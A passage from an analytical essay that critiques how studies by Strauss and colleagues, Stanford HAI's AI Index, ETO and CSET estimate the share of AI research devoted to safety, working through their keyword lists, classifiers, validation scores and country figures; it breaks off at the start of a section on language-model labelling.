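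They gave each institution credit for a joint paper in proportion to its share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half a paper. Every row of the table uses this method except the last, where each paper counts in full.

| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | 255 | 438 |
| Other generative AI | 1,272 | 3,140 |
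| All generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Safety and reliability share | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| Share with every paper counted in full | 15.1% | 11.5% |

In the study's appendix, the row labelled "All Generative AI" leaves out the safety papers, so they have to be added to it to get the total. For companies, 255 safety papers and 1,272 others make 1,527, and for universities, 438 and 3,140 make 3,578. Both sums match totals given elsewhere in the study. The unadjusted numbers also add up to the 9,439 papers in the abstract only if the safety papers are included. Safety papers are therefore about 17% of the company total and 12% of the university total, close to the 16% and 12% given in a footnote. Dividing by the "All Generative AI" row alone would give 20% and 14%.

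The total also has problems. For most institutions, Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". A transformer is also a piece of electrical equipment, so the total may include some unrelated engineering papers from the universities. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so the researchers collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's publications from the companies' websites. They still seem to have missed one of OpenAI's best-known papers, which has about 13,000 citations. They didn't search Meta's website, so their count of Meta's papers is probably too low.

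### Why 17% and 2% can both be right

The companies' 17% is more than eight times ETO's 2%, but the two studies divide by very different totals. ETO includes AI research of every kind worldwide, much of it applied. Strauss and his colleagues include only research from eleven leading institutions on generative AI, the kind of AI that most worries many safety researchers. Three of these institutions, Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, are also the largest producers of safety research in ETO's data. The studies also cover different periods, and Strauss and his colleagues count some work on privacy and policy that ETO would probably exclude.

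The eleven institutions also produce too little of the world's AI research to affect ETO's figure much. Their 9,439 papers would make up about 0.4% of the 2.25 million AI articles calculated from ETO's numbers. If we ignore the difference in periods, removing all of them would lower the worldwide safety share from 2.00% to 1.96%.

### Blog posts, system cards and unpublished work

A company's share also depends on what counts as a publication. Strauss and his colleagues count research posts on OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites as papers, unless a post only repeats a paper. They exclude system cards, in which developers describe a new model and its safety tests. A system card that reports dozens of tests therefore adds nothing to the company's safety count, while a short blog post can count as much as a long paper. Anthropic has only 62 papers in the study after adjustment, so a handful of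 posts could noticeably change its share.

These problems are worse in a small count from January 2026. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a Gemini model to estimate, from the titles alone, the probability that each was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve to the safety share of each company's output over time. OpenAI's share rose, DeepMind's rose slightly, and Anthropic's fell, which surprised Finke most.

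The fall at Anthropic may not be real, because the count missed a separate alignment blog where Anthropic publishes much of its safety research. A reader pointed this out, and Finke agreed to add the blog in a later version. Another reader objected to the comparison with DeepMind, which does a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models and can publish it freely. That work lowers DeepMind's safety share even if its language-model teams do as much safety research as those elsewhere. Finke had already warned that a post on a company's front page is not equivalent to an entry in a paper index, and that the companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did.

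The second reader's larger point was that companies rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models. Suppose a company publishes 20 safety papers and 80 others in a year, for a safety share of 20%. If it then keeps half of the others secret, its safety share rises to 33% even though its researchers are doing the same work. Something like this may be happening. Strauss and his colleagues found signs that the institutions they studied published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They also cite reporting that DeepMind may be holding research back for competitive reasons.

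Companies also keep some safety research to themselves, which has the opposite effect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that publishing a defence could help attackers get around it, and that some safety techniques also make models more capable and so have commercial value. They add that researchers may sometimes not want the work of writing a paper. Nobody outside a company knows how much of either kind of research stays unpublished, so the safety share of its published papers could overstate or understate the effort it puts into safety.

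## Counting by keyword: the AI Index and earlier studies

Once researchers have chosen a definition and a corpus, the easiest way to find relevant papers is to search for keywords. Stanford HAI does this for the AI Index, and in the latest edition it classified about 8% of papers at the four large general conferences as responsible AI.

### How a keyword count works

Researchers first need a list of search terms, which they usually collect from earlier studies and then prune. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025), which counts AI papers in the commercial index Scopus, began with 364 candidate terms and kept 203 after dropping the most generic. The remaining terms still included "image processing", which matched 579,306 papers, although plenty of image processing involves no AI. The five most common terms accounted for roughly half of the 5.2 million papers found,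 so the choice of a few terms can largely determine the size of a count.

They must then decide which parts of a paper to search. A term in the title usually reflects the paper's main subject, but many relevant titles contain none of the listed terms. Searching abstracts finds more relevant papers, but also more that mention a term only in passing. The matching rules also affect the count. A whole-word search for "audit" misses "audits", and a search for "XAI", short for explainable AI, can also return papers that test models from Elon Musk's company xAI.

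Researchers have to remove duplicate records and papers that have too little text to search. A paper that matches several terms should count only once in the total. If the researchers group the terms into topics, they can put a paper that matches several topics under one of them, count it in full under each, or divide it between them.

Keyword counting takes little effort and needs no labelled examples. Anyone with the same list, rules and corpus should get the same number, and a critic who objects to a term can remove it and see how the count changes.

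Keyword searches can pick up unrelated papers because words have several meanings. In computer vision, "alignment" often means lining up two images, and in machine translation it can mean pairing the words of two languages. "Bias" can mean prejudice against a group, but statisticians use it for systematic error in an estimate, and it is also the name of a constant in most neural networks. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) uses the papers of five conferences as its corpus instead of choosing papers by keyword, because AI terms turn up in so many disciplines.

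Researchers can have people or a language model read the matches and discard the wrong ones. This improves precision, but it cannot recover papers the search missed.

Vocabulary also changes, and recall falls if the keyword list isn't updated. A list from 2019 would probably lack "jailbreak", which became common only later. Suppose a search finds 80% of relevant papers when they make up 10% of a conference, and 60% when they make up 13.3%. Ignoring false positives, the measured share would be 8% both times.

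### Two early counts

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched the titles of 110,108 papers from AI, robotics and general computing conferences and journals. They used 28 terms, including "ethics", "privacy", "unemployment" and "fooling", after a longer list produced too many false matches. They dropped "control" because roboticists use it to mean steering machines, and "social" because it mostly appeared in "social networks". They then removed other irrelevant papers by hand.

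They found very few matches in 2017, with eight at AAAI, about one per hundred papers, and three each at ICML and NeurIPS (then called NIPS). Interest seemed to be growing at AAAI and at IJCAI, another general AI conference, but the other conferences showed no clear trend.

The method partly explains this, because the keyword list lacked "fairness", "transparency", "interpretability" and "safety", and titles leave out most of what a paper discusses. Prates and colleagues found that an ethics term in an abstract also appeared in the title only 11.5% of the time. Searching abstracts should therefore have produced several times as many matches. It is hard to explain why they report almost no difference.

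Some false matches also seem to have survived. In a group of engineering journals on subjects such as neural networks and fuzzy systems, the study counted 0.30 matches per title in 1991. Ethics is unlikely to have been so popular there. The keyword "society" may be one cause, because it also appears in the names of many professional bodies that publish journals.

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted papers by subfield, using separate queries for areas such as fairness, reward hacking and AI policy. They adjusted the queries in Scopus until about 90% of the sampled results were relevant, then ran them in Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019. They found that output had risen markedly since 2015, with most of the growth in interpretability and explainable AI, and that there was hardly any work on AI policy before 2018.

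A query can have 90% precision and still miss most of the relevant papers. The queries were also inconsistent. The one for explainability accepted either "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", but the one for interpretability required "artificial intelligence". A paper on fairness had to contain the word "ethics" to be counted. The query for AI ethics included "existential risk" and "superintelligence", so it would have counted much of what people now call AI safety as ethics.

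The technical papers also look rather unlike today's safety research. *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most of them, and common keywords included "fuzzy systems" and "genetic algorithms". Juric and colleagues acknowledge that their queries could over- or underestimate the size of the field and that they did not read all the papers. They also did not divide their counts by the total number of AI papers, so their results cannot show whether safety's share was rising.

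Newer work has replaced both studies. Silva covers AAAI, NeurIPS and ICML using abstracts as well as titles, and ETO searches the wider literature with a trained classifier.

### The AI Index's figures

Stanford HAI counts responsible AI papers at AAAI, NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, FAccT and AIES. The combined total was 329 in 2019, 1,278 in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025. The last two columns of the table compare 2025 with each earlier year.

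| Topic | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 | Change since 2024 | Multiple of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | 162 | 521 | 641 | +23% | 4.0 |
| Fairness and bias | 57 | 408 | 462 | +13% | 8.1 |
| Transparency and explainability | 89 | 355 | 405 | +14% | 4.6 |
| Privacy and data governance | 39 | 186 | 248 | +33% | 6.4 |
| All papers, each counted once | 329 | 1,278 | 1,521 | +19% | 4.6 |

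The four topic counts for 2025 add up to 1,756, which is 235 more than the number of papers, because a paper can belong to several topics. In 2019 the difference was 18. Researchers may be combining topics more often, or their abstracts may simply mention more topics.

Security and safety is the largest of the four topics, as it was in 2019, and has gained the most papers. Stanford HAI also calls it the fastest-growing, but privacy grew faster in 2025, and security and safety has grown the least of the four relative to 2019.

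The figures for single topics also vary widely from year to year. Privacy papers at NeurIPS rose from 48 in 2022 to 160 in 2023, then fell to 71 in 2024. Across the six conferences, the number of security and safety papers fell slightly in 2023 and then almost doubled. Some of these changes may be real, but changes in how the team collected or checked the papers could also produce such swings, so a one-year change in a single topic is weak evidence of a trend.

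Five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), so rising counts are to be expected. The AI Index also reports responsible AI as a share of each conference's papers:

| Conference | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| ICML | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ICLR | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| AAAI | 13.4% | 8.0% |
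| FAccT | 69.1% | 67.4% |
| AIES | 63.3% | 54.7% |

Stanford HAI describes the share at the four general conferences as flat since 2019, apart from the fall at AAAI. The shares at individual conferences changed more than this suggests. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), NeurIPS's share fell from 13.8% to 9.0% between 2023 and 2024, while ICML's rose from 3.4% to 8.2%.

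The description is more accurate for the six conferences together. Dividing the AI Index's counts by Silva's totals of main-track papers gives 9.0% in 2020 (489 of 5,417) and 9.5% in 2025 (1,521 of 15,945). If the share had stayed at its 2020 level, the number of responsible AI papers would still have risen to about 1,440 by 2025. Other counts show clear growth at some of the same conferences, a conflict discussed later.

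Silva's totals also imply that the AI Index calculates its shares by dividing by accepted papers, not all submissions. Stanford HAI called the papers it counted "submissions" in the 2024 edition and described the shares as relative to "total submissions" in the 2025 edition. Conferences reject most submissions, so dividing by them would make the shares much smaller. Multiplying the shares for 2025 by Silva's totals of accepted papers gives about 1,480 responsible AI papers, close to the published 1,521.

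### What the keyword list finds and misses

The appendix to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 62 terms. They range from phrases so specific that few abstracts can contain them, such as "trustworthy data curation", to broad words such as "attacks" and "justice". The table below uses invented phrases and assumes that each abstract contains no other listed term.

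| Phrase in the abstract | Matching term | Result before any checking |
|---|---|---|
| "jailbreaks that defeat safety training" | safety | Found |
| "mechanistic interpretability" | interpretability | Found, but under transparency |
| "predicting heart attacks" | attacks | Found by mistake |
| "adversarial learning for sharper images" | adversarial learning | Found by mistake |
| "causality in gene networks" | causality | Found by mistake |
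| "alignment with human preferences" | None | Missed |
| "reward hacking" | None | Missed |
| "gender stereotypes in chatbots" | None | Missed |

"Adversarial learning" can mean training a model to withstand attacks or training two networks against each other to produce better images, which has little to do with security. Checking the matched papers should remove most mistakes of this kind. The missed papers are a bigger problem, and several would be central to a narrow definition of safety.

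The team's exact search terms and scope are also unclear. The appendix gives "bias" as an example of the most ambiguous keywords, but the list includes that word only in longer phrases such as "bias mitigation". The appendix does not specify whether the search covered titles, abstracts or full texts. Without these details, nobody else can repeat the count exactly, and repeatability is one of the main advantages of using keywords.

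The 2026 edition's keyword list is the same as in the 2024 and 2025 editions, apart from a hyphen. People verified the matching papers for the earlier editions, but for 2026 people checked only papers that matched the most ambiguous keywords, and a language model judged the rest from their titles and abstracts.

The totals for 2019 to 2024 are identical in the last two editions, so Stanford HAI probably did not recheck the older papers. If so, the 19% growth in 2025 was calculated from a 2024 count checked by people and a 2025 count checked partly by a model. The change in checking might also help to explain why the shares of the four general conferences, which ranged from 7.6% to 13.4% in 2024, lay within half a percentage point of each other in 2025. The model may have applied one standard more consistently than a team of people had, though the conferences' interests may also have converged.

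### A rough test of recall

FAccT and AIES can be used to estimate how much the AI Index misses, because nearly all their papers should be about responsible AI. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* treats all 942 FAccT papers and 833 AIES papers in its corpus as AI ethics. If that is right, the AI Index's recall in 2025 was about 67% at FAccT and 55% at AIES.

This probably makes recall look somewhat worse than it is. The AI Index counts only four topics, so a paper on copyright or on the working conditions of data labellers could fall outside them. If only 90% of FAccT's papers belonged to the four topics, recall for FAccT would be 75%.

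But the list has gaps even within its own subject. Of the three words in FAccT's name, only "transparency" is a search term by itself. "Fairness" appears only in phrases such as "group fairness", and "accountability" does not appear at all. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a literature review, searched for "fairness", "harm", "ethics" and "biases". Such broad terms suit a review, because its authors will examine the papers anyway, but would give the AI Index's team many more matches to check.

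The fall at AIES from 63% to 55% is also suspicious, because AIES was still an ethics conference in 2025. Its papers may have shifted to topics or terms that the list does not cover, or the new checks may have been stricter.

These recall figures may not apply to the general conferences. Papers there often use standard technical terms on the list, such as "differential privacy" and "adversarial attack", which should raise recall, but papers on alignment that never mention safety would lower it. If the AI Index found two-thirds of the relevant papers at NeurIPS and made no false matches, the true share there would be about 12% instead of 8%. A better estimate would require hand-labelled papers from the general conferences.

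### The United States and China trade places

The strangest figures in the 2026 edition are those for individual countries. Stanford HAI gives the United States 788 responsible AI papers in 2024 and exactly half as many, 394, in 2025, while China's count rises from 322 to 812. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the reversal is sharp but considers it consistent with China's lead in AI publications generally. That lead might explain why China is ahead, but not why American output would halve in a year when the total rose by 19%.

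Part of the change could be real. Singapore's count rose from 39 in 2024, as reported in the 2025 edition, to 112 in 2025, and Hong Kong's rose from 46 to 98, so other places in Asia gained too. Chinese researchers may also be getting many more papers on every subject into these conferences, which would raise their responsible AI count without any change in their priorities. Neither explanation accounts for the fall in the American count.

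The country data have changed. For 2024, Stanford HAI's 2025 edition gave the United States 669 papers and China 268. The newer edition raises both figures by almost a fifth, although the worldwide total for 2024 is still 1,278. This could happen if the team began to credit more of each paper's co-authors. The top ten countries' counts for 2025 add up to 1,811, more than the worldwide total of 1,521, so one paper can count for several countries. But crediting more co-authors should raise American numbers, so a halving would need another cause, such as missing affiliations for American authors.

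Another possibility is that someone swapped the two countries. If the labels for 2025 were reversed, the United States would go from 788 to 812 and China from 322 to 394, which looks much more like an ordinary year. But the 2025 edition gave the United States 3,158 papers for 2019 to 2024, and adding 812 would make 3,970. The highest band on the new edition's map of cumulative totals ends at 3,900, so the error would have to be in the data and not just in the labels on one chart.

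Stanford HAI publishes the data behind its charts, so someone should be able to find out what happened. Until someone does, the figures are poor evidence that American researchers have turned away from responsible AI.

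## Training a classifier: the Emerging Technology Observatory's estimate

The AI Index's keyword list can miss an abstract about reward hacking. ETO's classifier can identify a safety paper that uses none of the expected phrases, because it learned from examples which words such papers tend to use. ETO's estimate of about 2% comes from this classifier, so it depends heavily on those examples, most of which nobody had read.

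### Approximate labels for 17,806 articles

ETO's staff collected possible safety articles from the AI part of its corpus and from relevant conferences, workshops and repositories. They read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 of these and labelled each as safety or not, following ETO's broad definition. They then added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles. They used 70% of the combined collection for training, 15% for validation and 15% for developing the method.

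To avoid labelling the rest by hand, ETO used weak supervision, which means training a model on labels that are quick to produce but often wrong. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes how this works. Analysts write labelling functions, which are rules that either label an article or leave it unlabelled. One rule might label an article as safety if its abstract contains "adversarial example", and another might label it as not safety if it appeared in a crop science journal.

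ETO wrote 83 of these functions, of which 69 looked for words, patterns, venues or publication dates and 14 used groups of articles with similar wording. ETO kept only functions with a precision of at least 74% on the development set. On average, about five functions labeled each article in that set, and their labels conflicted on about a tenth of the articles.

When rules contradict each other, Ratner and colleagues give more weight to the more accurate ones. They estimate each rule's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others, without using any hand labels. A majority vote would be simpler, but it would count a good rule and a mediocre one equally. Suppose two rules that are each right 74% of the time label an article as safety, and one that is right 95% of the time labels it as not safety. If the rules err independently and the article was equally likely to be either beforehand,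 the odds in favour of safety are (0.74/0.26)² to 0.95/0.05, or about 8 to 19. The article therefore has a 30% chance of being about safety, although a majority vote would have labelled it as safety.

ETO then trained a logistic regression on the approximate labels. This kind of model gives each feature of an article a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. It can identify safety articles that the rules miss because it also uses features that tend to appear alongside the ones in the rules. If many articles that mention adversarial examples also mention "perturbations", the model can learn to treat that word as a sign of safety research. Finally, ETO ran the model on every English-language article that its other models had tagged as AI.

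Ratner and colleagues found that models trained with weak supervision came within 3.6%, on average, of the performance of models trained on large hand-labelled sets. Later critics argued that training on 50 good labels could often work as well. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the critics' tests were too easy. On two harder tasks, with 31 and 77 categories, ordinary training needed more than 1,000 hand labels to match weak supervision.

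ETO had 2,806 hand labels for a task with only two categories, so it might have done just as well by training on them directly. If it split the hand-labelled articles in the same proportions as the whole collection, nearly 2,000 of them went into the training set. The model apparently learned from the rules' labels for those articles instead of the staff's. ETO's documentation doesn't report a comparison of the two approaches.

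Some of the growth that ETO measures could come from the rules about publication dates, if they treat older articles as less likely to be about safety. The effect could be small, since dates were only one of several kinds of evidence and the final model may not have used them directly. But it would be worth testing, because the growth figures receive so much attention.

### What the validation scores imply

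On the validation set, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. If both rates held across the corpus, about 32,900 of the 45,000 articles that ETO counted for 2018 to 2023 would be about safety, and the classifier would have missed another 8,300. The true total would be about 41,200, so ETO's count would be only about 9% too high.

The precision probably does not hold for the corpus, because a far larger share of the validation set was about safety. That share can be worked out with the help of ETO's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number. F1 is 76.3% for safety articles and averages 82.5% over safety and other articles, so it must be 88.7% for other articles. The reported scores are consistent with each other only if about 31% of the validation articles were about safety.

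For every 1,000 validation articles, that means:

| | Labelled safety | Not labelled safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really about safety | 247 | 62 | 309 |
| About something else | 91 | 600 | 691 |

The false positive rate is 91 out of 691, or 13%. If that rate held across the corpus, the classifier would have labelled about 13% of all AI articles as safety even if none of them were. It labelled about 2%, so its false positive rate there must be much lower. This makes sense because many of the articles that ETO's staff read were close to the subject, while most AI articles are on topics like diagnosing plant diseases and are easy to rule out.

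But we don't know how much lower the false positive rate is, and small differences matter. Suppose the classifier labels exactly 2% of AI articles as safety and its recall is still 79.8%. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, three-quarters of those labels would be right and the true share would be 1.9%. With a rate of 1%, only half would be right and the true share would be 1.3%. ETO acknowledges that the model sometimes produces false positives, but we can't determine from the published scores which of these cases is closer to the truth.

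A hand-labelled random sample of AI articles would settle it, if the sample were large enough to include a reasonable number of safety papers. In *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) used a random sample to evaluate CSET's newer label for research on developing large language models. They found a precision of 88% and a recall of 100%, although they used a language model to assign that label.

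The safety scores are also somewhat uncertain. If ETO split its hand-labelled articles evenly, the validation set contained only about 420, of which 130 were about safety. Precision and recall would then each have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

The table also implies that the classifier agreed with ETO's staff on 85% of the validation articles, whereas the staff and other CSET researchers agreed with each other 75% of the time. The two samples may have differed in difficulty, but much of the classifier's apparent error could be disagreement over what safety means.

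ETO has also been using the model since at least mid-2023. The corpus's change log lists no new version since then, though the model now labels articles from 2024. Like an old keyword list, it may miss papers that use newer vocabulary. If its recall has fallen, ETO's newer figures understate the growth of safety research.

### Three editions

ETO has published figures for three overlapping periods. *The state of global AI safety research*, from 2024, covered 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* covered 2018 to 2023. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* introduced the current figures, which cover 2019 to 2024. The Almanac is ETO's online dashboard of research trends.

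| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | About 30,000 | About 45,000 | About 56,000 (calculated) |
| Share of AI articles | About 2% | About 2% | About 3% (calculated) |
| Growth in yearly output | 315% | 312% | – |
| Citations per safety article | 33 | 28 | – |
| Articles with US authors | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Articles with Chinese authors | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Articles with European authors | 19% | 18% | – |
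| Top-cited articles with US authors | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Top-cited articles with Chinese authors | 20% | 18% | 16% |

"Top-cited" means the tenth of each year's articles with the most citations.

I calculated the 56,000 total from the country figures. ETO's current Almanac lists 11,829 safety articles for the United States, or 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,300. China's 6,772 articles, at 12%, imply about 56,400. Because the percentages are rounded, the US figures alone are consistent with any total from 55,000 to 57,700.

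The same method gives a current share. For AI as a whole, ETO lists 459,932 articles with Chinese authors, or 25% of the total, and 261,681 with American authors, or 14%. These figures imply a total of 1.84 to 1.87 million. Dividing 56,000 by 1.85 million gives 3.0%, but ETO's rounding means the share could be between about 2.9% and 3.2%. By ETO's own data, its 2% figure is out of date.

The rise since the first edition is smaller than it looks, because ETO presumably rounded the earlier share down to 2%. ETO's *The state of global AI research* puts the number of AI articles for 2017 to 2022 at about 1.2 million, and 30,000 is 2.5% of that. Its figures for branches of AI suggest a slightly higher total, which would lower the share to 2.4%. The share for all six years together therefore rose from roughly 2.4% to 3.0%, and some of that rise could come from changes in the data.

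For comparison, ETO counts about 130,000 articles on large language models between 2019 and 2024, nearly 200,000 on AI in medicine, and 23,000 on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles. It counts more than twice as many articles on AI safety as on autonomy.

Safety articles attract more citations than AI articles in general, which averaged 16 in each of the first two editions. The fall in the safety average from 33 to 28 may not mean much, since the later window contains newer articles that had less time to collect citations. The averages also depend heavily on a few papers. In the current data, the 14% of American safety articles that are top-cited receive about two-thirds of the citations to American safety research.

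### Growth inside a pooled share

ETO explains the steady 2% by noting that AI research as a whole is growing too. That is true, but its figures show safety growing much faster. Between 2017 and 2022, yearly safety output grew by 315%, so it was 4.15 times as large at the end as at the start. AI output grew by 121%, or 2.21 times. Safety's share of a single year's articles must therefore have changed by a factor of

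4.15 / 2.21 = 1.88.

It nearly doubled over a period that ETO summarised with one number. This result doesn't depend on the exact share or on what happened in the years between.

To see what the individual years could have looked like, assume that both kinds of output grew at a constant rate and added up to ETO's totals of 30,000 and 1.2 million:

| Year | Safety articles | AI articles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
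| 2017 | 2,190 | 130,000 | 1.7% |
| 2018 | 2,910 | 152,000 | 1.9% |
| 2019 | 3,860 | 178,000 | 2.2% |
| 2020 | 5,140 | 209,000 | 2.5% |
| 2021 | 6,830 | 245,000 | 2.8% |
| 2022 | 9,080 | 287,000 | 3.2% |
| All six years | 30,000 | 1,200,000 | 2.5% |

If the pooled share were exactly 2%, the yearly share would have risen from about 1.3% to 2.5%. In either case, the pooled figure reflects the share in the middle of the period and is a poor guide to the share at the end.

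Comparing one edition with the next hides the growth further, because consecutive windows share five of their six years and a sharp rise in the newest year is pooled with the five before it. ETO noticed an especially big jump in 2023, but its headline estimate stayed at about 2%.

The growth figures still depend on the classifier. As in the earlier example with hypothetical papers, a constant false positive rate would make the share appear to grow more slowly than it did, while the rules about dates could make it appear to grow faster. I trust the direction of the trend more than the factor of 1.88.

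The current country figures support the same conclusion. The Almanac also gives AI totals for nine of the ten countries that produce the most safety articles. The table shows seven of those nine, with shares calculated from ETO's counts and growth measured from 2019 to 2024.

| Country | Safety articles | Share of the country's AI articles | Growth in safety | Growth in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
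| United States | 11,829 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% |
| China | 6,772 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 3.9% | 139% | 43% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 3.2% | 119% | 48% |
| India | 2,327 | 1.2% | 1,481% | 212% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3.4% | 137% | 43% |
| Japan | 931 | 1.6% | 130% | 14% |

AI safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all nine countries. India's 1,481% growth started from a very small base. If the growth rate was constant, its output would have risen from about 65 articles in 2019 to about 1,000 in 2024.

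The large American companies Microsoft (7.0%), Amazon (7.9%) and IBM (9.0%) devote a higher share of their AI papers to safety than the United States as a whole does. These shares are well below the 17% that Strauss and colleagues report for companies, but that figure covers only generative AI.

### Why the American share halved

The American share of safety articles fell from 40% to 30% and then to 21%, too fast to be explained by a shift of one year at a time. ETO's documentation explains part of the drop.

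An article counts for a country if at least one author lists an organisation there. According to ETO, an article without affiliations stays in the worldwide total but may not count for any country. Missing data can therefore lower every country's share. This might explain why China's share stayed at 12% even though its safety output grew quickly.

However, missing data alone would usually lower the American and Chinese shares without changing the ratio between them. But the United States had 3.3 times as many safety articles as China in the first edition, 2.5 times as many in the second and 1.7 times in the third. Something else must also have changed the ratio, such as faster growth in China or corrections that affected the two countries differently.

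Between these editions, the American share fell from 40% of 30,000 articles to 30% of 45,000. The number of American articles still rose by 1,500, from 12,000 to 13,500, while the rest of the total rose by 13,500. The corpus's change log lists no revision of affiliations between the editions, so the documentation doesn't show how much of the change was real. One possible cause is that affiliations for the newest articles had not yet arrived, since ETO warns that metadata as well as publications can lag.

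ETO says of this change that American authors of top-cited articles had dropped "a couple percentage points relative to European authors" and that the difference might not be meaningful. This is odd, because its own figures show the American share of those articles falling from 58% to 44% while the European share rose from 15% to 17%, which narrowed the gap by 16 points.

**From 30% to 21%.** In October 2025, ETO switched from affiliation data that came mostly from its sources to data from its own matching system. The new system added more than 3.5 million country affiliations, but it also corrected errors, which lowered some publication counts. ETO also dropped Web of Science, which removed some articles.

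The revision seems to have come between the second and third editions, because the ranking of organisations changed sharply. In the second edition, Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most safety articles, and Tsinghua was the only top-ten institution outside the United States. In the current data, Carnegie Mellon is first, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences come next, and Google is not in the top six. Dropping 2018 from the data and adding 2024 is unlikely to have changed the ranking this much by itself.

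The American count also fell, from about 13,500 to 11,829. It should have risen, because the newer window replaced an early year with a recent one and American safety output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. If the count had stayed at 13,500, it would have been 24% of the current total. Changes in the data therefore seem to explain at least three, and probably more, of the nine percentage points that the American share lost.

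Some of the decline over the three editions is probably real, because the American share of all AI articles also fell, from 18% in the first edition to 14% now. If the American share of safety articles had fallen in the same proportion, it would have gone from 40% to 31%. It fell ten points further, either because other countries' safety research grew faster relative to their AI research or because the corrections removed an unusual number of American safety articles.

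None of this shows that American researchers are losing interest in safety. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that safety made up 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones between 2017 and 2021. The current figures are 4.5% and 1.5%. Missing affiliations affect these percentages less than they affect paper counts, because they reduce both the safety papers and the total AI papers credited to a country.

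### Clusters of papers that cite one another

The year before ETO launched its classifier, CSET tried a citation-based method. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map of the scientific literature in which software had grouped papers that cite one another into clusters. They looked for clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which covers ways for an AI system to learn what people want instead of following a fixed goal.

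The Observatory's researchers first used a keyword list to find clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a listed term and at least half were about AI. This gave 42 clusters. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers from each cluster and kept 13 clusters. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each remaining cluster and discarded any cluster in which less than 40% of the sampled papers seemed relevant.

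The eight remaining clusters contained 15,197 papers. Clusters made up mostly of AI papers contained over 1.9 million, so Toner and Acharya concluded that safety might be "less than 1 percent" of AI research. Dividing the two gives 0.8%. Multiplying each cluster's size by the fraction of its papers they estimated to be relevant gives about 12,700 safety papers, or 0.7%.

Clusters can bring in papers that use none of the keywords. If most papers in a cluster study how to fool image classifiers, an unusually titled paper that cites them and is cited by them probably belongs there too. But a cluster has to be included or excluded as a whole. Toner and Acharya dropped a cluster on language processing, and with it lost the roughly 16% of its papers that were about interpretability.

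They also left out a cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risk and superintelligence because it wasn't mainly technical. That cluster included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so their count omits even that paper. Another cluster of 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples, made up 29% of the total. The count reflects what researchers cited heavily in the late 2010s more than the breadth of safety research.

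Toner and Acharya describe their brief as exploratory. Its lower figure does not contradict ETO's 2%, because they covered three areas, left out fairness and bias, and used data that ended earlier. Their count is hard to repeat because CSET rebuilt the map before they published and the original clusters disappeared, though they listed the closest new cluster for each. ETO still publishes a dataset of research clusters, which now includes patents.

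### Repeating the count

Licensing restrictions prevent ETO from releasing its full corpus, but it publishes many of CSET's labels in its Emerging Technology Overlay, a free set of files that adds them to OpenAlex records. ETO updates the overlay monthly and uses the same classifiers as for the Almanac. The version that CSET (2026) released on 25 May is a 2.8-gigabyte download.

Each record has the identifier of an OpenAlex publication and fields that include "is_ai" and "is_ai_safety". To calculate a yearly share, a reader would:

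1. Match the overlay's identifiers to OpenAlex to get each publication's year.
2. Count the publications for which "is_ai" is true, year by year.
3. Count those for which "is_ai_safety" is also true, and divide by the first number.

This would replace the constant-growth table above with actual yearly figures. Blank fields, which the files omit, need some care. The safety field is blank, not false, for every publication without an AI tag, and the AI field is blank for publications with no English title or abstract.

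The totals won't match the Almanac's exactly, because OpenAlex is only one of the corpus's five sources and a reader who uses it alone doesn't get ETO's merging of duplicates. The safety label is also only true or false, with no score, so readers can't use the overlay to test a stricter threshold.

A reader can check the label by drawing a few hundred AI publications at random from those labelled safety and a few hundred from the rest, then reading their abstracts. The first sample would give an estimate of the label's precision, which ETO's validation set cannot provide. Checking the rest would take longer, because a sample of 300 would contain only one or two missed safety papers if 0.5% of the remaining articles were about safety. Even that rate would add about 9,000 papers to the total of 56,000.

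## Having a language model read every abstract

ETO had to write 83 rules and train a model on their output before it could label its corpus. A large language model can skip both steps by applying a written definition directly to each abstract. The conference tracker behind the 8.3% figure uses a large language model.

### From a definition to a label

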